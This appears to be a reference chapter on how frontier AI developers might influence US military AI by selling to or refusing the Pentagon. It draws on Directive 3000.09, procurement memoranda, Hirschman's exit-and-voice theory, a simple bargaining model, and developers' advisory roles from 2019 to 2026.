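# Influence over Military AI: Selling to Defense Agencies versus Refusing

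## What influence over military AI means and how it could be shown

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that sorts satellite images to weapons that pick their own targets. For a long time, defense contractors built most of it to order. In the past few years, armed forces have also begun to buy general-purpose models of the kind the public uses to answer questions and write code. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable of these models. They are usually called frontier AI developers.

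Sales to the US military grew quickly, as the dates in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* show. Harris and Cho wrote this brief for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares analysis for members of Congress. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks. In July 2025 four American developers signed contracts with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million each. By May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025 introduced "Department of War" as a secondary name for the department, so its documents may carry either name (CRS, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

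A developer that receives an offer from the Pentagon has roughly four options. It can sell without conditions, usually by accepting an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the buyer do anything the law permits even if the developer's own rules forbid it. It can sell with conditions on how the buyer uses the model, such as requiring a person to review its output before anyone acts on it. It can sell for some purposes, such as translation or cyber defense, and decline others. Or it can refuse to sell. The second and third options overlap. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic sought contract conditions that would keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, a request that led to litigation.

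Developers who sell to defense agencies often hope to shape military practice from within, while those who refuse often hope that others will follow until refusal becomes a norm. Both are hoping for influence, which here means a change in military safeguards, doctrine or norms that would not have happened without the supplier or adviser. The change may be one the company did not want, for example if its refusal provokes the ministry into setting stricter terms for every later supplier.

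### Safeguards, doctrine and norms

Safeguards limit what a system will do. For example, a model may decline certain requests, or a weapon may break off an attack when it leaves the area its operator set. Engineers with access to the system can test its safeguards directly.

Doctrine is the official guidance on how forces should fight and use their equipment, and it can change while the software stays the same. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how the US armed forces decide what to fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the account by Bloomberg News, whose reporters had read the unpublished text. A new chapter envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The document also warns commanders against relying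 too much on AI output, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Norms are shared views of what is acceptable, and the views of rivals and other states matter too. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and wants a ban. Campaigners want a rule of "meaningful human control", which is stronger than anything in current US policy. Norms are the hardest of the three to observe, because a state may hold back out of conviction or because it does not yet have the weapon.

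A company may succeed with one of these kinds of influence and have no effect on the others. For example, a safeguard in one developer's model does not affect a competitor's model on the same network.

### How a frontier model reaches a military user

A developer's influence over military AI starts with its usage policy, the rules it writes for all its customers. Until a contract incorporates the policy, it is only the company's statement of what it intends to allow.

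The next stage is the contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies, including Defense, and found that defining requirements and contract terms was among their main difficulties in buying AI. Since June 5, 2026, government negotiators have also had instructions from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also speed up the adoption of models from several vendors, which makes losing any one of them less disruptive. Agencies are to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct"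 at odds with the policy, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, and a developer could argue that a limit both sides agreed to in advance is different from switching a system off, but relying on that argument would be risky.

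The developer then prepares the model and its safety stack, the technical safeguards around it. These include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline some requests, and filters and classifiers that detect forbidden uses. The developer can loosen or tighten the stack for a government customer before delivery. After delivery, under the June memorandum, material changes need the government's approval, presumably including changes meant to make the model safer.

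The model often goes next to an integrator, a contractor such as Palantir that builds it into a larger military system. The integrator connects the model to data, writes the instructions that accompany each request and designs the user interface. It may hold the Pentagon contract, with the developer as a subcontractor that has no direct relationship with the people using the model.

The finished system runs on government networks, which are often classified when used for intelligence and operations. Pentagon rules for AI coding tools that took effect on September 8, 2026 give some idea of the terms. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers may put non-public information only into AI services that run on the department's own systems and have its approval. Suppliers must guarantee that they will not share government prompts or train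 outside models on them, and must let designated authorities audit and monitor use. These terms sensibly protect the department's secrets, but they leave the monitoring to someone other than the supplier.

The user, perhaps an analyst or a planner, is at the end of the path and works with the integrator's software under a command's orders. The user may never have read the usage policy that the process began with. According to an announcement that Soldier Systems Daily (2026) reposted, a department office for "super intelligence" is now responsible for getting such tools to the forces and supports Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software.

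### Directive 3000.09

A supplier's conditions are best measured against the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. Its central sentence requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find, track and rank the candidates.

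Autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the reviewers check that the weapon can finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input. They also check that its testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

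This review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal systems, or weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming materiel under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogs AI legislation.

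The directive neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot, though readers often assume it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons and explains that the required human judgment is about how, when, where and why to employ them. A commander who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch has exercised that judgment, and the weapon may then operate by itself. A developer that wants a person to approve every strike is therefore asking for more than the Pentagon requires of itself. The Arms Control Association also noted that the 2023 version of the directive, like the one before it, does not define "appropriate levels".

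The directive's scope matters even more for frontier models, because it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that summarizes intercepted messages falls outside it, and one that drafts lists of possible targets probably does too, if the military treats it as planning software rather than part of a weapon. The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

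The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update. A week after the memorandum appeared, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment. Later in September, a Military Times report on a congressional hearing still cited the 2023 text, and no replacement seems to have become public by early December.

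### Four tests of a claimed influence

Companies and advisers have an interest in claiming that they made a difference, and ministries sometimes have an interest in agreeing. To judge these claims, it helps to ask whether practice changed or only the written rules did, whether the change would have happened anyway, whether it lasted, and whether outsiders can check it.

The Pentagon's record on its own AI principles shows why a written principle alone is weak evidence of influence. In 2021 it issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten AI projects, out of more than 300 under way. KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets,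 but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so these figures do not measure the whole department, but they do show that getting a principle into a Pentagon memo does not by itself change what engineers build.

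The question most often skipped in claims of influence is whether the change would have happened anyway. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* already included the sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment in 2012, years before any developer had a frontier model to sell. When the 2023 version came out, an official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called it "a clarification, not a major change." A supplier who obtains a contract clause repeating that sentence has therefore gained very little. The same caution applies to changes a company dislikes. The April 2026 targeting doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a comprehensive, multiyear process. That explanation may be convenient, but the timing alone does not disprove it.

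A safeguard can be real and still not count as influence, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a developer sells an air command a model that ranks possible targets, and the contract requires the software to hold each recommendation until an officer types a reason for accepting it. The command's old software sent its rankings straight to the planners. Officers now reject some recommendations that would earlier have gone through, so practice has changed. But three months before negotiations began, the commander had ordered the same pause for all new targeting tools after a near miss in an exercise, and the losing bidder had already built it into its product. Officers would be typing the same reasons without the developer's clause. The clause might still deserve some credit later if a new commander wanted to drop the pause but the contract still required it.

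Because of that possibility, how long a change lasts should be a separate question. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded its predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, less than two years after President Biden signed it in October 2024. Some commitments formally remain in force after the means to carry them out are gone. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with a center for analysis and training that federal law requires it to operate. According to Military Times, the department's inspector general found in a review released in May 2026 that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for the data platform had ended and the senior steering committee no longer met. A reasonable sign of a lasting change is that it remains in effect after the officials who agreed to it leave.

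Outsiders have difficulty checking claims of influence even when the policy itself is public. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The latest public edition of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018. The hardest case so far is the Tomahawk missile that struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the US-Iran war in February 2026 and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven Smart System, had helped to identify the school as a target. By the September hearing the Pentagon had not released its findings, and its annual reports on civilian casualties need not state whether AI contributed to an incident. A claim of influence that outsiders cannot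 check may be true, but they have no good reason to believe it. A sworn court filing or an auditor's report deserves more weight than a press release from either side.

### Why older cases are needed

The AI record alone cannot show whether selling or refusing works better. Frontier models have been on classified networks only since about 2024, too short a time to learn which arrangements last. Much of the evidence that would answer the other questions, including contracts, system settings and records of use, is secret or commercially confidential. At the same hearing, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information on military uses of AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than government disclosure. Evidence from these sources tends to concern scandals, so it would include little about safeguards that worked.

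Older cases make up for some of this. Decades after the Vietnam War or the US renunciation of biological weapons, historians can read declassified files and participants' recollections, compare what advisers recommended with what officials did, and see whether the result outlasted the government that produced it. But these cases are less similar to military AI today. A landmine is a single product with one purpose, whereas the same language model can draft supply orders and sort targets, and its maker can keep changing it after the first sale.

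The older cases also involve people in different positions. A supplier can withhold its product, and its leverage (its ability to get a condition accepted because the buyer would lose something by refusing) depends on how easily the buyer can replace it. A paid adviser, such as a research institute under contract, may see secret plans that a supplier never sees, but its client can ignore its advice. An outside scientist, with no contract or product, works through publications, testimony and public standing, and so has more freedom to object but usually knows less about what is being planned. Investors influence the company rather than the ministry. Even if shareholders persuade a manufacturer to stop making a weapon, the military may buy it elsewhere, so their effect on the battlefield depends on both the company's decision and the military's.

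Success or failure in one position is therefore uncertain evidence about another. If scientists helped to end a weapons program, that would not show that a company could do so by selling to it. If a manufacturer failed to change a ministry's mind, that would not show that the ministry's advisers had no influence. Frontier AI developers are harder still to compare, because some of them supply models to the Pentagon while also advising officials on the policies that govern those models. If the policy then moves in the direction they wanted, it may be impossible to tell whether the sale or the advice caused the change.

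## Exit, voice and bargaining power in theory

The choice between selling to a ministry and refusing resembles one that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an association or a government gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A shopper who switches brands exits, and a party member who argues against the leadership uses voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman wanted to know how each affects the other.

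### How exit and voice affect each other

When customers leave a firm, its revenue falls and its managers have a reason to look for the fault, although nobody has told them what it is. Hirschman pointed out that this works best if only some customers leave quickly, because their departure warns managers while the slower customers keep the firm solvent long enough to recover. Managers learn more from voice, but complaining takes time, and managers can ignore people with no bargaining power.

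Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who would complain most are often the first to leave. Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it. Shippers who cared about good service switched to trucks instead of fighting for better trains, and public money covered the railway's losses, so its managers lost their critics without feeling much financial pressure. He saw the same danger in public schools, which lose the people most likely to demand improvement if the parents who care most about teaching choose private schools.

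The threat of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to a member who might leave than to one who cannot. Voice is therefore most likely to work when leaving is possible but hard enough that people try to change things first.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people in an organization after a better alternative has appeared. It delays exit, which gives voice time to work. A loyal member's threat to leave can be especially effective because everyone knows the member would rather stay. But leaders who are sure of their members' loyalty can safely ignore them. Hirschman placed the boycott, in which customers leave but promise to return once the firm changes, on the border between exit and voice. A developer does something similar when it declines a defense contract but names the terms it would accept.

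Some organizations affect people who have left them. Parents can take their child out of a public school, but they will still live among the people it educates. Hirschman accepted that someone in this position might reasonably stay to stop things from getting worse. He also saw that this reasoning can justify staying almost indefinitely, because the worse the organization becomes, the more harm a departure seems likely to do. Likewise, a developer that refuses the Pentagon will still live in a world with American military AI. This is a fair argument for taking part, but a supplier could repeat it at every stage, however badly things were going.

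### Officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

Hirschman thought Americans were unusually ready to leave places, jobs and products they disliked, and he ended his book's discussion of American life by asking why hardly any senior official had resigned in public protest over Vietnam. He drew part of his explanation from an article by James Thomson. According to the Overseas Press Club of America, which gave the article an award, Thomson was a special assistant at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff.

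Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, described an "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset was a reputation for being effective, which came from training, style and connections. Opposing the main line of policy too often put that reputation at risk, so officials chose their moments and were tempted to give way on the present issue to have influence on later ones. Thomson saw this in senior men with wealth and a secure place in history as well as in younger staff. Resigning was also unattractive because American cabinet members, unlike ministers in a parliamentary system, have no seat in the legislature to go back to, and an official who left would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad.

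Those who did speak up faced what Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When Under Secretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the war, colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They periodically asked him to make his case, and then escalation continued. Thomson supposed that this let Ball feel he had fought for what was right and let the others feel they had given the opposing view a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted Bill Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Hirschman added that a dissenter with an official role becomes predictable, which makes the objections easier for colleagues to discount.

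Staying inside did not guarantee access either. As Vietnam became more sensitive, senior generalists took over the decisions and shut out the specialists, who were more pessimistic. The White House used its doubters to calm critics. Thomson's senior colleague on East Asia, who shared his doubts, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, writing to prominent opponents and meeting delegations of Quakers and clergymen. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and lost a fight to add a question mark to its title.

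Thomson's account comes from one participant whose side had lost the argument. He wrote it after leaving for Harvard, to explain how a bad policy came about. It gives good reason to think that insiders kept quiet, but much less reason to think that resignations would have changed the war. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had said nothing or left before the autumn of 1966. People who leave also do not always speak out. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a review marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hirschman's book, notes that James Mattis resigned as defense secretary in late 2018 over deep disagreements with President Trump but did not criticize him publicly until June 2020.

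A company that supplies a ministry can fall into the same trap. It may accept a use it dislikes so that officials will consult it about the next one, and the ministry can point to the company's presence when critics ask about safeguards. From outside, this looks much like sensible patience. An observer can try to tell the two apart by asking whether the company decided in advance what would make it leave, and whether its objections changed any decisions, since Ball's case shows that the number of objections proves little.

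### Where a supplier fits

Hirschman mainly wrote about customers and members, and a company selling to the Pentagon is neither. The Pentagon, as the customer, can exit by moving to another developer, or use voice by pressing its current developer to change the usage policy. If a good rival is available, it has little need to argue. A defense ministry that argues hard over a supplier's terms may be doing so because it cannot easily leave, so a public quarrel does not always mean the supplier is weak.

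A defense ministry may hardly notice when a supplier refuses to sell to it if it can buy something similar elsewhere, and its budget does not shrink. A firm that loses a customer loses money, so it feels the loss even if it never learns why the customer left. The ministry is more like the Nigerian railway, where outside funding protected managers from the consequences of losing their best customers.

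Hirschman's point about schools applies more directly. If the developers most concerned about human review of targets withdraw first, the ministry buys from companies that care less, and no one in the contract negotiations presses for review. This is probably the best theoretical argument for selling. But it assumes the concerned developers would have spoken up if they had stayed, and Thomson's account is a reason to doubt that.

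A supplier can combine exit and voice more easily than Hirschman's customers usually could. A company that refuses a contract can still object in public, as an outside scientist can, while one that signs learns more but may have to keep what it learns confidential. Economists' formal models of shareholder exit and voice, covered in the section on investors, are of limited use here because a supplier has no votes in the defense ministry and no shares in it to sell.

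The framework fits a developer's employees well because they can protest inside the company or quit. If those who most oppose military work all quit, the company will lose the staff most likely to notice when a limit on that work is weakening.

### Dependence before and after installation

Hirschman treated bargaining power as one thing that makes voice effective, but did not explain in detail where it comes from. Organization theorists did so in the following decade, building on the sociologist Richard Emerson's argument that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. Pfeffer and Salancik's resource dependence approach, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), applied this idea to organizations, which must obtain money, materials and approval from others to survive. AcaWiki's summary of the book lists three sources of dependence: how important the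 resource is, how concentrated control over it is, and how much discretion the holder has over its allocation.

Dependence can give either side more bargaining power. A ministry depends heavily on a frontier model if its planners use the model every day, only one company makes anything as good, and that company decides who may use it and for what. The company depends on the ministry if it needs the revenue or the security approvals that only government can give. One of Pfeffer and Salancik's two case studies examines the effects of government control on American defense contractors, so in their defense example the supplier is the controlled party. A frontier developer with large civilian sales depends less on the government than a shipyard with one customer does, unless the government can also threaten the civilian sales.

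Groups within a ministry also want different things. *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a university lecture, describes an organization's dominant coalition as the groups that decide what it does, some with more say than others. An intelligence office that relies on a model may accept a limit that a procurement chief rejects on principle, so the supplier's leverage depends on which of them has the final decision.

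Dependence also changes over time. In the 1970s and 1980s, the economist Oliver Williamson studied investments that are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it. Before a contract, a buyer may have many bidders to choose from. Once buyer and seller have adapted to each other, leaving is expensive for both. Williamson called this change the fundamental transformation. Either side can then use the other's sunk investment to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up.

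With military AI, the buyer might invest in connections to classified data, tests of the chosen model, security approvals and staff training. The seller might invest in cleared engineers and a version of the model built for government networks. Either side could then hold up the other. The developer could announce a new restriction after planners had come to rely on the model. The ministry could wait until the developer had paid for the government version and then demand the removal of a restriction it had accepted earlier.

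Williamson expected the parties to foresee the danger and protect themselves with long contracts or by bringing the work in-house. A ministry can also keep a second supplier ready. The White House memorandum of June 2026 relies on both contract terms and multiple vendors. These precautions may cost more than they save. Williamson thought competition would tend to eliminate inefficient arrangements, whereas resource dependence theorists thought large organizations often have the freedom to pay for autonomy. A ministry is especially likely to have that freedom because it faces no competitor at home.

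If software from an integrator such as Palantir lets a command swap one language model for another with modest retesting, the command depends less on the model's developer and more on the integrator. The developer could then have little leverage even if its model is excellent.

Supplying something the other side needs does not guarantee leverage. In the autumn of 1963, Thomson and others at the State Department believed that the United States could use its economic and military aid to make South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, govern better. Thomson later listed this belief among his examples of wishful thinking. His article suggests one reason the hope failed. US officials had made Vietnam crucial by publicly describing it that way, and a supplier can hardly threaten to leave a client it has called indispensable.

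### A small bargaining model

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A ministry uses supplier A's model, which is worth V_A to it. The supplier insists on a limit, for example that an officer must review each proposed target, and this costs the ministry L in time or lost uses. The best rival that would sell without restrictions offers a model worth V_B, and switching to it would cost S. The ministry will tolerate the limit if

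V_A − L ≥ V_B − S

Rearranging this gives the most costly limit that it will tolerate:

largest tolerable L = V_A − V_B + S

| Situation | V_A | V_B | S | Largest tolerable L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has a clear lead | 100 | 90 | 15 | 25 |
| The rival improves | 100 | 98 | 15 | 17 |
| Switching also becomes cheaper | 100 | 98 | 5 | 7 |
| Every rival holds the same limit | 100 | 40 | 5 | 65 |

Suppose that the officer's review lowers the value of A's model to the ministry by 20. At first, keeping supplier A is worth 100 − 20 = 80 and switching is worth 90 − 15 = 75, so the ministry keeps A and accepts the review. When the rival's model improves to 98, switching is worth 83 and the ministry leaves, although neither A's model nor its limit has changed. If the switching cost also falls below 8, the ministry would leave even over a limit that lowered the value of A's model by only 10.

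In the last row, moving to another frontier developer would not help the ministry, because it would pay to switch and still face the limit. Its best unrestricted alternative is now weaker, perhaps an older model that it runs itself, and is worth 40. Supplier A can now insist on a limit that reduces its model's value to the ministry by up to 65, although the model is no better than before.

In this model, the supplier's leverage comes from its lead over the best unrestricted rival and from the cost of switching, S. The supplier therefore has least leverage when the parties write the contract, before the ministry has installed anything. If S is zero at that point and the rival is worth 90, the largest tolerable limit is 10, against 25 after installation. A supplier may be tempted to sign first and ask for more limits later, but a sensible ministry will anticipate this and ask at the start for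 a promise not to add any.

The number of rivals matters less than the quality of the best one willing to sell without restrictions. If nine developers refuse and a tenth offers an unrestricted model worth 98, the largest loss of value the agency will tolerate from supplier A's limit falls from 65 back to 7. If the tenth model is worth only 70, the agency will tolerate a loss of up to 35. A partial refusal can still increase leverage, as long as the companies with the best models take part.

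Joint refusal is also hard to sustain. Suppose all the developers hold a limit that lowers the value of supplier A's model to the ministry by 20, to 80. A rival's model worth 98 without the limit would be worth 93 after switching costs. The ministry would gain 13 by switching, so it would be willing to pay the rival up to 13 extra to drop the limit. If the limit lowered the value by 60 instead, the gain would be 53. The more a shared limit constrains the ministry, the more the ministry will pay a developer to abandon it. In the United States, competitors who openly agree to refuse also risk breaking antitrust law. Companies that reach the same position separately are legally safer but less able to rely on one another.

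### When the supplier holds firm

The outcome depends on the supplier as well as on the ministry's tolerance. If the ministry rejects the limit, the supplier must drop it or lose the sale. It will keep the limit only if it values the limit more than the combined loss from the contract and any punishment. Suppose it values the limit at 30 and the contract at 20. It will keep the limit if punishment adds a loss of 5, and drop it if punishment adds a loss of 15. A ministry that cannot easily replace a supplier can therefore still get the limit dropped by threatening the supplier's other business. One such threat is a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that lets agencies exclude a company's products on national-security grounds. "The limits AI suppliers wrote into Pentagon contracts" covers the punishment that Anthropic faced.

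What the supplier gets for its 30 depends on how the ministry responds. If the ministry gives way, the limit governs how forces use the model. If the ministry buys an unrestricted rival instead, the supplier has kept its own product out of uses it objects to, and may have kept the trust of its staff and customers, but the military does what it would have done anyway. A company that cares only about battlefield outcomes should hold firm only when the ministry is likely to give way or end up with a worse substitute, or when its refusal is likely to influence others. A company that also cares about its own part in the outcome has reason to refuse even when it expects to change nothing. Companies' public statements rarely separate these motives, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a refusal failed.

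### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single bargain, but both sides usually expect to bargain again. A ministry may reject a limit that would barely affect it because it fears that every other supplier will ask for the same. It may also punish a supplier to warn the rest, even if doing so hurts the ministry too. A supplier that threatens to leave and then stays makes its next threat less credible. A company caught in the effectiveness trap loses influence this way, by repeatedly conceding to preserve it. Neither side knows the other's payoffs, so both may push too far by mistake.

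The law can determine the outcome before bargaining starts. If a statute already forbids a use, the ministry gives up little by accepting a contract clause that also forbids it, so the clause is easy to obtain. If a presidential instruction forbids agencies to accept certain clauses, officials may have to refuse a limit they would gladly have accepted. In the model, the ministry keeps to any limit it has accepted, but in practice a supplier may be unable to check whether it does.

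Staff can affect how much a supplier gains or loses by signing a contract. If engineers would resign over an unrestricted contract, signing one becomes less attractive to the supplier, and if enough of them left, the model would become less valuable to the ministry too. Other employees may want their company to support the armed forces and object to a refusal, so staff pressure does not always favor limits.

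The model's most important omission is persuasion. It treats L as fixed, but much of a supplier's or adviser's work inside a ministry is arguing that L is smaller than officials think. If tests convince a commander that officers catch enough bad recommendations to justify the delay, the ministry no longer loses anything on balance from the review and will keep it whoever supplies the AI model. This influence needs no leverage and may outlast the contract, though it is hard to prove that the commander would not have ordered the review anyway.

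## AI developers' input into Pentagon AI policy, 2023 to 2026

If developers can persuade a defense ministry from inside, their advice should show up in the documents that govern military AI. The Pentagon and the White House have issued several such documents since 2019, and people from technology companies were in contact with officials during much of the work. It is easier to show that a company answered officials' questions, lent them staff, commented on drafts or let them test its models than to show that this affected the documents.

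### Principles from an advisory board

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the defense secretary, recommended a set of ethical principles for military AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board, and its members included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Milo Medin, a Google vice president. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020 with modest changes. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can disengage or switch off a system if it behaves in unintended ways.

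People from technology companies clearly helped write this policy, but they did so as appointed advisers and were not bargaining over a product the Pentagon needed. The Pentagon wanted principles and would probably have adopted some without their help, so they influenced the content.

The principles have lasted in written policy, but project teams do not always follow them, according to the GAO's 2026 survey. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the Pentagon's AI policy, traces how the principles led to a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work and then to a Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments for project teams. *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says experts from industry, universities and government helped make the toolkit. The principles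 also reached allies, because the Pentagon later developed a version of the toolkit with NATO, as its responsible AI director said at a conference covered by Breaking Defense.

### Task Force Lima

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo led a team of officials from across the department and the intelligence agencies. Industry and academia were to take part as subject-matter experts, according to an announcement carried by DoD ManTech.

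DefenseScoop reported that the task force's first product was interim guidance on generative AI, which the department kept internal, citing sensitivities. Outsiders therefore cannot compare it with what companies had told the task force. In October 2024 DefenseScoop was still asking about the final report without getting a direct answer.

The public version, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), came out that December. It warned about invented answers, security weaknesses and immature testing methods, and advised leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited to the task. It also recommended more pilot projects, faster security approval for language models on the main cloud services, and licenses for frontier models. It said the Pentagon should rely on commercial products and do its own research only where those products fell short.

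These recommendations suit companies that sell models, but the Pentagon also had good reasons to want them. The summary does not credit any developer with a particular idea, and most informed advisers in 2023 would have listed the same technical weaknesses. The industry experts may have made the advice more accurate, but there is no sign that they changed its direction.

The new AI Rapid Capabilities Cell replaced the task force with $100 million for its early work, including $35 million for four pilots using frontier AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell*. At the briefing, Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, said responsible AI really meant asking whether models perform the way their users want. Her definition is close to the 2020 principle of reliability but leaves out much of the other principles. On the same day, the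 CDAO published a toolkit to help project leaders apply its "Guidelines & Guardrails" memorandum on generative AI (CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024)).

### Developers change their own rules

While the task force was working, the companies were revising their rules on military use. OpenAI's usage policy had explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that phrase in a general rewrite. It kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national-security uses fitted its mission and cited its cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

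Anthropic made a narrower change in June 2024, keeping its general usage policy but announcing that it could write exceptions into contracts with selected government agencies. An exception could, for example, let an agency use Claude, Anthropic's model, for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its prohibitions on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. Meta had also barred military use of its Llama models but dropped the ban later in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Google revised its 2018 AI principles in 2025 (see "What refusals by AI companies have changed").

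OpenAI revised its policy about 17 months before its $200 million Pentagon contract became public. The Washington Times reported the contract in the summer of 2025. The revision cannot have been a concession in negotiating that contract, but it may still have been preparation for selling to the government, since a company can see without a formal demand that its ban closes off a market.

### The October 2024 memorandum

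President Biden's national security adviser called National Security Memorandum 25 the country's "first-ever strategy for harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). In it, Biden pressed agencies to adopt frontier models. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing a human from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also barred them from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained, accountable staff oversaw the estimate.

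Developers were most clearly involved in testing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, examine their models before and after release. The memorandum then made the institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary tests. Officials could learn from such tests what the models could do, but the tests are not evidence that a company proposed any item on the list of forbidden uses.

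Some items in the framework clearly did not originate with AI developers. The Pentagon had already promised, in almost the same words, to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The rule on constitutional rights largely restated existing law. The condition on casualty estimates went further and is more likely to reflect outside influence, but no public document seems to credit a developer with it. The framework also fails the durability test, because in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum it was based on.

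### The July 2025 awards

When the Pentagon announced its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, officials said the partnerships would broaden the department's experience with frontier AI and help the companies understand national-security needs (CDAO 2025). The officials did not mention a role for the companies in making policy.

The contracts gave the companies a role in advising the Pentagon on AI policy. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. All four companies agreed to give feedback on the department's strategies for adopting frontier AI, join tabletop exercises (simulations of real situations), and forecast risks their future models might create. Google's agreement required it to "inform DOD and CDAO strategy"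 and lead seminars on responsible deployment. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military operations, threats and plans for AI.

The published passages are the strongest documentary evidence that selling gives a developer access to the people who write policy. They are weaker evidence of influence, because they require the companies to give advice but do not require the Pentagon to follow it.

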